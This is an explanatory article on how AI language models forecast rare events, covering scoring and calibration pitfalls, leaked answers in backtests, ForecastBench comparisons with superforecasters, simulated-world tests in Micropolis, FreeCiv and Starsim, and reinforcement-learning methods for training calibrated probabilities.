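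To reach thousands of questions, testers usually combine different kinds of events, such as coups, earthquakes and bankruptcies. The total number of events can then match the forecast even when the forecasts for each kind are wrong. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to each of 500 coups and 500 earthquakes, but the true probabilities are 1.9% for the coups and 0.1% for the earthquakes. About ten of the 1,000 events will happen, as the model forecast, even though its forecasts are about half the true probability for coups and ten times too high for earthquakes. Testers could find these errors by scoring the two groups separately, but only with a much larger sample, because they should expect about one earthquake in every 1,000 earthquake questions.

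Calibration can even favour the less useful forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each of them a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, because one cardinal in 100 becomes pope. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to everyone else. If a favourite wins, one in five of the 10% forecasts has come true, so this forecaster looks badly calibrated. But the log score for naming the winner is 3.3 bits, compared with 6.6 for the forecaster who treated all the cardinals alike. (If an outsider wins, it is 7.6, so one conclave can't show whether the choice of favourites was skilful.)

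When common and rare events share one average score, the common ones dominate it. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on every common one has an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who gives 5% on every rare event but lowers the score on the common ones from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.099, which is better because lower scores are better. The log score narrows the gap but still favors the second forecaster. If that forecaster's improvement comes from well-calibrated forecasts of about 82% and 18%, the averages are 0.50 bits for the first forecaster and 0.49 for the second.

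A tester should at least report common and rare events separately, and compare each result with a constant forecast of the base rate. On events with a 1% base rate, a model can get a seemingly excellent Brier score of 0.01 by always answering 0%. The mix of subjects can also affect scores, even on ordinary questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models on Polymarket questions and found that one model's score varied more across subjects than overall scores varied across Claude models.

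### Judging forecasters only by the disasters

After a disaster, people look for whoever predicted it. Suppose earthquakes strike ten of 1,000 towns. A careful forecaster gave every town a 1% chance, and an alarmist gave every town 90%:

| Average log score | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| The ten towns that had an earthquake | 6.64 bits | 0.15 bits |
| All 1,000 towns | 0.08 bits | 3.29 bits |

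Anyone who looks only at the ten towns will conclude that the alarmist was an excellent forecaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) found the same reversal in a simulation that compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one that was deliberately much too high. The extremist's log score was far worse across all outcomes (5.90 compared with 1.22, where lower is better) but better on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.88 compared with 2.30).

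Scoring forecasts only when the event occurs makes a proper score improper. False alarms then go unpenalized, so the best strategy is to forecast disaster with certainty every time. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people (the country's supreme court later acquitted the scientists). An estimate of 0.1% before the earthquake may have been wrong, but we can't conclude that from the earthquake alone.

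The same problem can arise with less dramatic events. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that reviews its sales forecasts only on days when it runs out of strawberries. The shop will find that those forecasts were too low, even if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing the questions before anyone knows the answers and then scoring all of them. They can also safely group questions by forecast and check how often events given a 1% probability happened.

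Someone who cares mainly about extremes can use a weighted score that stays proper. One such score treats all outcomes below a threshold as a single outcome, "nothing extreme", and penalizes forecasters who gave that outcome too little probability. In the simulation, scores of this kind again ranked the extremist last. But Lerch and colleagues found that the plain log score was generally at least as good at detecting which forecast was better.

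### Choosing questions by their true probability

Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting rare events according to their true probability, before they know any outcomes. This is possible in a simulation, but selecting events this way introduces a different bias. For example, if 50 towns each have a 1% chance of flooding and another 50 each have a 19% chance, the best forecast from someone who can't tell them apart is 10% for every town, which is perfectly calibrated. If a tester selects only the towns with a true probability of at most 5%, the same forecasts look ten times too high. For the remaining towns, they look too low.

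Any forecaster with imperfect information will show some of this bias. Lee and colleagues note that their models receive only a written report on each simulated world, while the true probability depends on the world's complete state. Even an ideal forecaster's estimates would therefore tend to look too high on the selected questions, so a high average forecast doesn't by itself show that a model overestimates rare risks.

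The selection also rewards anyone who lowers every forecast:

| Forecast for every town | Excess bits, 1% towns | Excess bits, 19% towns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

If a test used only the 1% towns, the forecaster who does much worse overall would get the better score. Testers can guard against this by scoring the questions they did not select as well. They can also include a reference forecast that uses only the information the models had, to show how much of the apparent exaggeration was avoidable.

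### Calibration in the tail

A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about extremes. A calibration chart with ten groups typically puts forecasts of 0.1% and 9% in the same group. For yes-or-no questions, a simple check is to add up all the forecasts below 1% and compare the total with the number of those events that happened. If 2,000 such forecasts average 0.5%, about ten events should happen, though anything from 4 to 17 would be unremarkable.

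Forecasts of amounts, such as rainfall, need a further check. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) requires that, as the threshold for "extreme" rises, amounts above it occur as often as the forecasts imply and exceed it by as much as the forecasts imply. Suppose the forecasts for 10,000 days give an average chance of 1% of more than 100 mm of rain. About 100 such days should occur, and on about half of them the rainfall should exceed the median that day's forecast implied for rainfall above 100 mm. If rainfall exceeds that median on 80 of the 100 days, the forecasts get the number of extreme days right but underestimate how extreme they are.

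A forecast can pass the ordinary calibration checks and fail the tail checks, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that the reverse can also happen. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, so a better score can't replace the tail checks. For example, a forecast could match the true distribution of earthquake magnitudes up to 9.5 and be badly wrong above that, with little effect on its expected score. But the tail checks need extreme events, and the five earthquakes of magnitude 9 or above since 1900 are far too few.

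### Answers that leak into the test

Finding out whether each of 300 rare events happens can take years, so researchers often run a *backtest*, in which a model forecasts events whose outcomes are already known. A single leaked answer can distort the result. Suppose three of 300 events happened, and a model gave each of the 300 a 1% chance, for a total log score of 24.2 bits. If the model has memorized one of the three from its training data and gives it 99%, the total drops to 17.6 bits, a 27% improvement due to memorization rather than better forecasting.

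The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues found that one data set included only questions settled by January 2024, though some had much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a "yes" can settle such a question early. At least 3.8% of that data set and 10% of another had this flaw. It is especially harmful for rare events. If 1,000 events each have a 1% chance of happening in the first year of a long period, a backtest that uses only questions settled by the end of that year will contain the ten or so events that happened and none of the roughly 990 that are still open. Testers should include a question only if they could have confirmed either answer by the date of the test.

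Questions that researchers generate from old news have a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would ask that in advance, so the wording suggests that the answer is yes.

Restricting a web search to old pages doesn't fully prevent leaks. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. A page supposedly from January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Stated training cutoffs are unreliable too. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, gave the correct date of a US–China summit in November 2023 after a prompt told it that its cutoff was November. (It may have guessed, since newspapers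 had already discussed the visit.)

Paleka and colleagues don't prove that these leaks inflated any published result. The safest test is to ask the model questions that are still open and record its forecasts at that time. Using only events from after the model's release is almost as good, if the model can't search the web and nobody has since updated its instructions.

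## What forecasting tests show

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which avoids leaked answers by asking about things that haven't happened yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program writes from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The main score is a version of the Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty. According to Epoch AI, it runs from 0 to 100, higher is better, and an uninformed guess gets 50.

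### Level with the best human forecasters

The human benchmark on ForecastBench comes from *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several language models. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

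Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The Forecasting Research Institute considers this significant because such questions often require judgment about "novel, one-off events". But it cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also notes that the ranking could change as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit a tie better than a win.

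Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the old human baseline. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss and revise them in teams. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, also from Good Judgment, reports a worry that with new AI systems entering the test every two weeks, one will eventually beat a fixed human score by chance.

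A live comparison resolves much of the complaint about age. Metaculus asks a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems, or bots, to forecast the same open questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot, so the best people may remain slightly ahead.

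The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but doesn't seem to have published any results by early December. Even so, there is good support for Alexander's (2026) view in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at traditional forecasting questions. Alexander adds that we still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones.

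### How much of the score comes from the market

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters each market question with the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged:

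| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than an uninformed guess without the market price, and slightly worse than copying the price when they were given it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the price. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is a little more accurate than the older price given to the models. After correction for multiple comparisons, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

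Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Without the correction, both beat it by a statistically significant margin, and Dominus argues that they don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it topped the same leaderboard. Copying alone can't explain Cassi's score, but some of its lead over the market could be luck.

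Good Judgment describes a test by the Financial Times in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. The system's explanations show that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. This is sensible when a market exists, but someone asking a language model about a first-ever event often has no market price to give it.

### Why a tie doesn't settle the question

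Many of the market questions sound one-off but concern events with close parallels. Good Judgment gives the examples of whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can answer both from long records of goals and temperatures. Results on such questions are weak evidence of how a system would handle an event without close parallels.

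ForecastBench includes many unlikely events. Dominus found that half of its market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. But each question resolves only once, and the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 resolved questions. If all 57 had concerned events with a 1% chance, there would be a 56% chance that none of them happened. If none did, a forecaster who answered 0.1% every time would have a Brier score 0.0001 better than one who correctly answered 1%. The superforecasters' actual lead over the market was 0.0173, so even a tenfold error on rare events would barely affect the ranking.

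A good overall score is still some evidence of skill at rare events, because the same habits of searching for and weighing evidence should help with them too. Measuring that skill directly would require knowing the true probabilities of real events, which nobody knows.

### Replaying a world a thousand times

Lee and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, avoided this problem in ForecastBench-Sim by asking about simulated worlds. The test works as follows:

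1. The researchers run a simulation up to a chosen moment, the *snapshot*.
2. A program writes a report on the world at that moment, including the history of its main quantities and a log of events.
3. A language model reads the report and answers questions about what will happen next.
4. The researchers continue the simulation from the snapshot 1,000 times, with different random numbers each time.
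5. They take the share of these replays in which an event happens as its true probability, and compare the forecast with that.

If a plane crashes in 12 of the 1,000 replays, for example, the true probability of a crash is about 1.2%, though it could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.9%. This estimate is far more informative than a single real year without a crash.

The researchers tested 24 models, from the fairly weak Llama 4 Scout to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. All have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The models had no search or other tools, so the results apply to plain language models, not to elaborate systems such as Cassi's.

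### Disasters in a simulated city

The main test of rare events used Micropolis, the open-source version of the 1989 game SimCity. The researchers ran 15 cities without a player while disasters struck at random, and paused each city after 20 and 30 game years. They then asked 25 questions about each of four periods of three to ten years, such as whether there would be a nuclear meltdown, two or more tornadoes, or a plane crash.

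That made 3,000 questions per model. Of these, 940 were *tail questions*, meaning the event happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of them. The average true probability was 1.5%. Every model overestimated it, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%.

The researchers scored these forecasts in excess bits, the expected loss compared with stating the true probability. For an event with a true probability of 1.5%, a forecast of 5% costs 0.03 bits, 10% costs 0.09, and 30% costs 0.42. These are some of the results:

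| Forecaster | Capabilities index | Excess bits on tail questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every question | – | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 156.8 | 0.049 |
| Claude Fable | 162.5 | 0.084 |
| GPT-4.1 | 137.5 | 0.101 |
| Base rate from the other cities | – | 0.124 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 133.0 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 144.1 | 0.599 |

More capable models generally overestimated less. The rank correlation between a model's capability and its average forecast was −0.68, though Claude Fable, which scores highest on the index, came only sixth on the tail questions. The panel doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which would probably overestimate less if the trend continues.

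No model beat a constant forecast of 5%, but that comparison is unfair because only someone who knew how the researchers had selected the questions could have chosen 5%. The base rate is a better standard, and 16 of the 24 models beat it. For each question, the base rate is the average true probability of the same event over the same period in the other 14 cities.

Selecting questions by their true probability makes even an unbiased forecaster seem to overestimate rare risks. The base rate shows the size of this effect here, because it is neither too high nor too low on average across all 3,000 questions but still lost 0.124 bits on the tail questions. The selection could therefore account for much of the overestimation by GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable. It is a weaker explanation for the eight models that did worse than the base rate, although the base rate had the advantage of using results from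 other cities.

The prompt may also have contributed. Lee and colleagues told the models that their forecasts would be judged by the Brier score, under which the difference between 1% and 5% hardly matters. They didn't test whether naming the log score instead would have produced lower forecasts.

On the 983 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, some models' forecasts were too high on average and others' too low. All but one model beat a constant forecast of 50%, and 17 beat the base rate. So the city test shows that models' forecasts are rarely low enough when an event is very unlikely, not that models exaggerate every risk.

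### Wars that had hardly begun

A second simulation, of the strategy game FreeCiv, produced the opposite error. Five computer-controlled civilizations founded cities, made discoveries and fought wars. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and replayed each one to turn 210. At turn 60, hardly any civilization had captured or destroyed a city or completed a wonder, such as the Great Wall. These events became common later, so the models had to forecast likely events that were almost absent from the record they were given.

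| Questions | Average true probability | Models' average forecast | Average base rate from the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tail questions | 2% | 21% | 17% |
| 750 mid-range questions | 50% | 31% | 48% |

The models' forecasts hardly depended on the true probability. For mid-range events, the forecasts averaged 26% when the true probability was about 9% and 38% when it was about 91%. On another 50 questions about events that were at least 95% likely, every model did worse than a forecaster who always answered 50%.

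No model beat the base rate on the mid-range questions. The base rate's excess Brier score was 0.074, and the best model's was 0.103. The base rate again had an advantage because it came from seven other games that had already finished. Lee and colleagues note that those games show the later growth more directly than a report that stops at turn 60. This is a good reason to use comparable cases when an event has barely begun in its own record, since a forecaster can learn more from similar histories that have gone further.

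The researchers' selection of questions explains little of this underestimation. They spread the mid-range questions evenly across the range of true probabilities, which favours a constant forecast of 50%. But the base-rate forecast averaged 48% on the same questions. When the researchers reweighted the questions to undo part of the selection, the models' average score and ranking hardly changed.

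The kind of question mattered more. For questions about whether one civilization would be ahead of another, such as in population, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average, and they followed the true probabilities much more closely. For questions about whether something would happen or whether a quantity would reach some level, the forecasts were 21 to 26 percentage points too low. The models could often identify the stronger civilization, but could not predict how much would change over the rest of the game.

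Nine models beat the base rate on the tail questions, but they were the nine that gave the lowest forecasts overall, which lowered their scores on the mid-range questions. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of the 24 models on tail questions and 22nd on mid-range ones, while Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on mid-range questions and 18th on tail ones.

The two simulations don't support a simple correction such as halving every forecast. In FreeCiv, halving would lower the average forecast from 21% to about 10% on tail questions, but also from 31% to about 15% on mid-range questions, where the true figure was 50%. A user would first have to know whether a question was about a tail event or a mid-range one.

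### Upper estimates that are too low

For FreeCiv questions about amounts, such as how many cities a civilization would capture, the models gave percentiles. The result should exceed a forecast's 75th percentile no more than 25% of the time. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, results exceeded the 75th percentile 56% of the time, averaged across models. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain about 90% of results, but it contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model.

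The models' upper estimates were too low in eight of the nine groups of questions. The exception was the number of wonders the civilizations would complete in 150 turns, where the upper estimates were too high and the result exceeded the 75th percentile only 8% of the time.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the same error in real data. They gave 28 models the early weeks of measles seasons in individual American states, from 1928 to 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, the number of cases exceeded the 75th percentile of the models' forecasts 82% of the time. Most prompts contained only the numbers, without mentioning measles. Adding the label didn't help. On a smaller set of seasons tested both ways, the share was 86% without the label and 92% with it.

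The measles figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers used data from the whole season to choose sufficiently large outbreaks and to start each forecast before the peak. Even a very good forecaster who didn't know this would have looked too cautious, because it was reasonable to allow for the chance that cases would soon decline. The researchers also call the analysis exploratory because they had first expected to find an error in the lower estimates. The FreeCiv questions on amounts didn't have this selection problem, so they are better evidence.

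Upper estimates matter for unprecedented events because a record-breaking value lies above everything seen so far. In the city, the models gave too much probability to rare disasters, but in FreeCiv they gave too little to amounts far above the current ones. Someone worried about a record flood could therefore ask a model for the probability that the water rises above a given height, and separately for the height it has a 5% chance of exceeding, because at least one answer must be wrong if the two imply different risks.

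### One question or fifty

The models' estimates of rare events also depended on how many questions they received at once. In the main test, each prompt about a city contained 50 questions. The researchers gave eight of the models 1,000 of the city questions again, in groups of different sizes:

| Questions per prompt | Excess bits, tail questions | Excess Brier score, mid-range questions |
|---|---|---|
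| 1 | 0.241 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| 25 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.134 | 0.067 |

With one question per prompt, the models overestimated the probability of the tail events by 15 percentage points on average. With four questions, the overestimate fell to 10 points, and with 50, to 7. The events and their true probabilities were the same in each format, so the way the researchers selected the events can't explain the difference. At least half of the overestimation in the one-question format must have had a cause other than selection.

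Some of the error came from models copying the prompt, which gave 0.65 and 0.03 as examples of how to write an answer. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the questions when they came one at a time, but to only 1.9% when they came in pairs. If it did this equally often on tail questions, copying 0.65 alone added about 16 percentage points to its average forecast for them. GPT-4.1 also often repeated the examples. But removing every answer of 0.65 lowered the loss with one question per prompt only from 0.241 to 0.208 bits, so copying was not the main cause.

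Lee and colleagues don't identify the main cause. One guess is that a list of 50 possible misfortunes makes it more obvious that most of them won't happen. The longer prompts mainly lowered the forecasts. They didn't clearly help the models tell more likely disasters from less likely ones, since the correlation between forecasts and true probabilities stayed between 0.60 and 0.65.

Lowering forecasts improves them only when they are too high. In FreeCiv, changing from one question per prompt to several dozen reduced the average loss on tail questions from 0.556 to 0.332 bits but worsened results on every other kind of question. On 231 mid-range questions that appeared in both formats, the average forecast fell from 42% to 33%, further below the true average of 49%. The two runs were on different days, and two models ran on different servers, so the format may not account for all of the change.

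Most people ask a chatbot one question at a time, the format that did worst on rare events. Including several related events in one prompt may lower the estimates, but judging by the FreeCiv results, this is probably worth doing only when there are other reasons to think the event is rare. It also seems wise to leave example probabilities out of the prompt, or at least to distrust an answer that matches the example.

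### News during the game

The researchers also tested how models respond to evidence. After a model made a forecast in FreeCiv, they revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost at least three cities, and asked the same question again. They took the true probability given that fact from the replays in which the fact held.

When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time. But the changes were too large on average. Across all 400 cases, the average forecast moved by 17 points, while the true probability moved by 7. Overall, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

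The models did worst when the fact and the question concerned the same quantity. For example, a civilization that has lost three cities will probably have fewer cities later than it otherwise would, but it may also found or capture new ones. In such cases, 23 of the 24 models would have done better to keep their original forecasts.

Simply asking again could have changed the answers, so the researchers repeated 100 of the cases and told the models there was no new information. The forecasts then moved by 2.7 points on average, compared with 18.7 points when the models learned a fact about the same cases. The models were therefore adjusting their forecasts in response to the evidence, but often by the wrong amount.

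### How much the models could have known

Some of the errors were unavoidable because the reports left out part of each world. In FreeCiv, for example, the report contains no map, so it doesn't show when an army is next to a poorly defended city.

The third simulation shows that missing information only partly explains the models' poor forecasts. It used Starsim, which simulates how a disease spreads, with four populations of 5,000 people each. The report gave the infections over the first 20 days and facts about the disease, such as how long people stay infectious. The models then forecast how many more people would be infected by day 40 or day 60. A standard set of epidemic equations, using only numbers from the report, beat 17 of the 24 models, so most of the models could have made better forecasts with the information they had.

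The models did better relative to simple methods when the researchers told them about a vaccination campaign planned for day 21. No report described an earlier campaign, so the models couldn't infer its effect from past infections alone. In the mildest epidemic, vaccinating half the population reduced the typical number of new infections by day 40 from 1,669 to 388. All 23 models with a complete set of answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and 22 of them did better than they would have by reusing their own no-vaccination forecasts.

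The vaccine is an encouraging example of an event with no precedent in the record the models were given. The prompt stated its effectiveness and the share of people who would receive it, so the models could work out its effects from those numbers. In the FreeCiv games, they had to judge how quickly wars would spread without any such numbers. Vaccination is also common in the training data, though, so this test doesn't show how well the models would handle an intervention that nobody has described before.

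### More reasoning and unfamiliar worlds

Another reason for caution is that the researchers set most models to their lowest level of reasoning. They retested seven models on 200 of the mid-range FreeCiv questions at the next level up. Five improved and two got worse, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. On the vaccination questions, the average error was about a quarter lower in an earlier run at the models' default settings than in the run at the lowest settings. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning helps most when there are numbers to calculate. But the researchers didn't run a similar check on rare events, so the overestimation in the city might shrink if the models reasoned for longer.

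DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning per prompt despite the low reasoning setting, so its results hint at how more reasoning affects forecasts. It ranked eighth in general capability but fourth on the city's tail questions and second on its mid-range ones. In FreeCiv, it ranked only 18th on the mid-range questions. A single model can't show that reasoning caused these results, but they don't suggest that more reasoning would fix every error.

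The models probably also knew the games from their training data. To measure this for Micropolis, the researchers wrote 206 statements about how the program works, and the models answered true, false or unknown. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and "unknown" scored zero. Claude Fable averaged 0.90 points per statement, but it had an advantage because the researchers used it to draft the test. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.73, and Llama 4 Scout −0.11. Some models confused Micropolis with later SimCity games. GPT-5 Mini, for example, answered "true" to 60% of the statements about features that exist only in those games.

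Among models of similar general capability, those that knew more about Micropolis tended to make better mid-range forecasts, but not clearly better forecasts of rare events. Knowing the rules may therefore not be enough to estimate a small probability well, though the evidence from 24 models is only suggestive.

Models that do well in the simulations also tend to do well on some real questions. Across 18 models, the combined score from all three simulations has a rank correlation of 0.90 with Metaculus's leaderboard, though general capability explains much of this agreement. The correlation with ForecastBench is only 0.37 across 17 models, which is consistent with no relation. A model's place on ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in these simulations, though the specialised systems at the top of ForecastBench did not take part.

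The simulations were in one respect easier to forecast than a truly unprecedented event, because people have written about SimCity and Civilization for decades. Lee and colleagues suggest changing the simulated worlds and withholding some of their rules to test whether models can forecast in a world that works differently from any described in their training data.

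## Whether training can teach suitable uncertainty

Developers can train a model on questions with known answers and reward it for good probabilities. To help with unseen events, the training has to make the model well calibrated on kinds of question it wasn't trained on. The model must also generally give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, or it could pass the calibration test by giving every event the average rate.

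An uncertain forecaster should sometimes give a probability far from 50%. If one of 100 cardinals will become pope, someone who knows nothing about them should give each a 1% chance. A model that had learned to express doubt by answering 50% would give each cardinal a 50% chance, and its probabilities would add up to 5,000% instead of 100%.

### Rewards from resolved questions

The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out different answers and the training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, applied it to forecasts in five steps:

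1. A program takes news articles from before a chosen date and writes a yes/no question about a later event.
2. The model reads only news from before that date and writes four separate chains of reasoning, each of which ends in a probability.
3. Another model, with access to later news, determines whether the event happened.
4. Each forecast earns a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The best possible reward is zero.
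5. The training program subtracts the average of the four rewards from each one. It then makes the reasoning with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose the four forecasts are 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The rewards after the subtraction are as follows:

| Forecast | If the event doesn't happen | If it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.11 | −1.31 |
| 5% | +0.08 | −0.39 |
| 10% | +0.03 | +0.30 |
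| 30% | −0.22 | +1.40 |

Even if an event's true probability is 5%, any single outcome rewards an extreme forecast more than a forecast of 5%. If the event happens, training pushes the model's forecast toward 100%, and if it doesn't, toward 0%. Over many questions, these pushes should balance at the true probability, because the log score is proper.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 such questions and then tested it on 293 later questions that people had written for Metaculus. The model's calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104 and its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. It also outperformed a model from the same family that had seven times as many parameters but had not received this training.

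### Why rare events are hard to learn from

Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and a model tries forecasts of 0% and 1% under the Brier score. In 99 cases out of 100, the event doesn't happen, and the forecast of 0% earns 0.0001 more reward. In the remaining case, the forecast of 1% earns 0.0199 more. That is about twice the other 99 differences combined, so the model should eventually learn to answer 1%.

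Training will teach suitable uncertainty about rare events only if it includes enough cases where they happen. If 100 questions each concern an event with a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. *Future-as-Label* adjusts the model after every 32 questions. If all 32 concerned such events, about 72% of these batches would include none that happened, and every adjustment from those batches would push the forecasts down. The study also limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so its training can't teach a model to recognise a one-in-a-million risk.

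Rare cases must also keep their full weight in training, but a common method removes it. The method subtracts the average reward for a question, then divides by the standard deviation of that question's rewards. With two forecasts, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however much their rewards differed. If the forecasts are 0% and 1% and the event happens once in 100 cases, the model is pushed toward 0% 99 times and toward 1% once, with equal strength each time. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on models that choose when to answer, likewise reports that standardising rewards in this way favours the majority outcome. It also found no robust benefit from using a proper score to reward the reasoning itself.

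*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on Polymarket questions. With the division and without other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model reasoned that the probability was "almost zero" and answered 0.000.

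Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish. With penalties for such text and a much larger set of questions, the share was 13.1%. A lower share isn't necessarily better, since a model that rarely gives a probability below 10% can't identify very unlikely events.

The best version averaged seven forecasts from a model trained with another method that avoids the division. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Its calibration error was 0.062, compared with 0.089 before training and 0.093 for o1. Polymarket's prices did better on both measures, at 0.151 and 0.043. The researchers trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because a model trained on repeated questions starts to memorise the outcomes.

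### Training on a single subject

Training can greatly improve a model's probability estimates when the test questions closely resemble the training questions. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) used the log score to train the open model GPT-OSS-120B on monthly indexes of supply disruption for 25 countries and 88 products. The model read recent news and estimated the chance that an index would jump the next month by at least one standard deviation of its usual monthly change. The 4,972 training questions ended in September 2025, and the 452 test questions covered the next four months.

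| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Disruptions among its 46 highest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 0.053 | 16 |
| Same model before training | 0.143 | 0.174 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 4 |
| 14.9% for every question | 0.095 | 0.045 | – |

Calibration error fell from 0.174 to 0.053, but much of the improvement could come from learning how often disruptions occur. Disruptions followed 14.9% of the training questions and 10.4% of the test questions, so a constant forecast of 14.9% has a calibration error of 0.045 on the test questions, slightly better than the trained model's. There is stronger evidence that training helped in the 46 test questions to which the trained model gave its highest probabilities. Disruptions followed 16 of them, compared with about five expected from 46 questions chosen at random.

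We can learn little about unprecedented events from these results. The countries and products were the same in training and testing, and a single cause could have affected many of them during the same month. The researchers also left out the years before 2022 to avoid the extreme volatility of the COVID-19 shock, but this removed the event in the record that a forecaster would have found hardest to foresee.

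*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) found improvements in both calibration and discrimination. The researchers collected 96,000 biological hypotheses that experiments had already tested, such as whether a particular drug makes a particular gene less active in one type of cancer cell. A model saw up to 16 related results, but not the decisive one, and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

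Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

The researchers then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in several ways. One version, which outputs a number directly instead of writing it as text, ranked the true hypothesis higher 82% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.177. Versions that wrote out their probabilities were better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.032 compared with 0.066. After training, reasoning before answering no longer helped.

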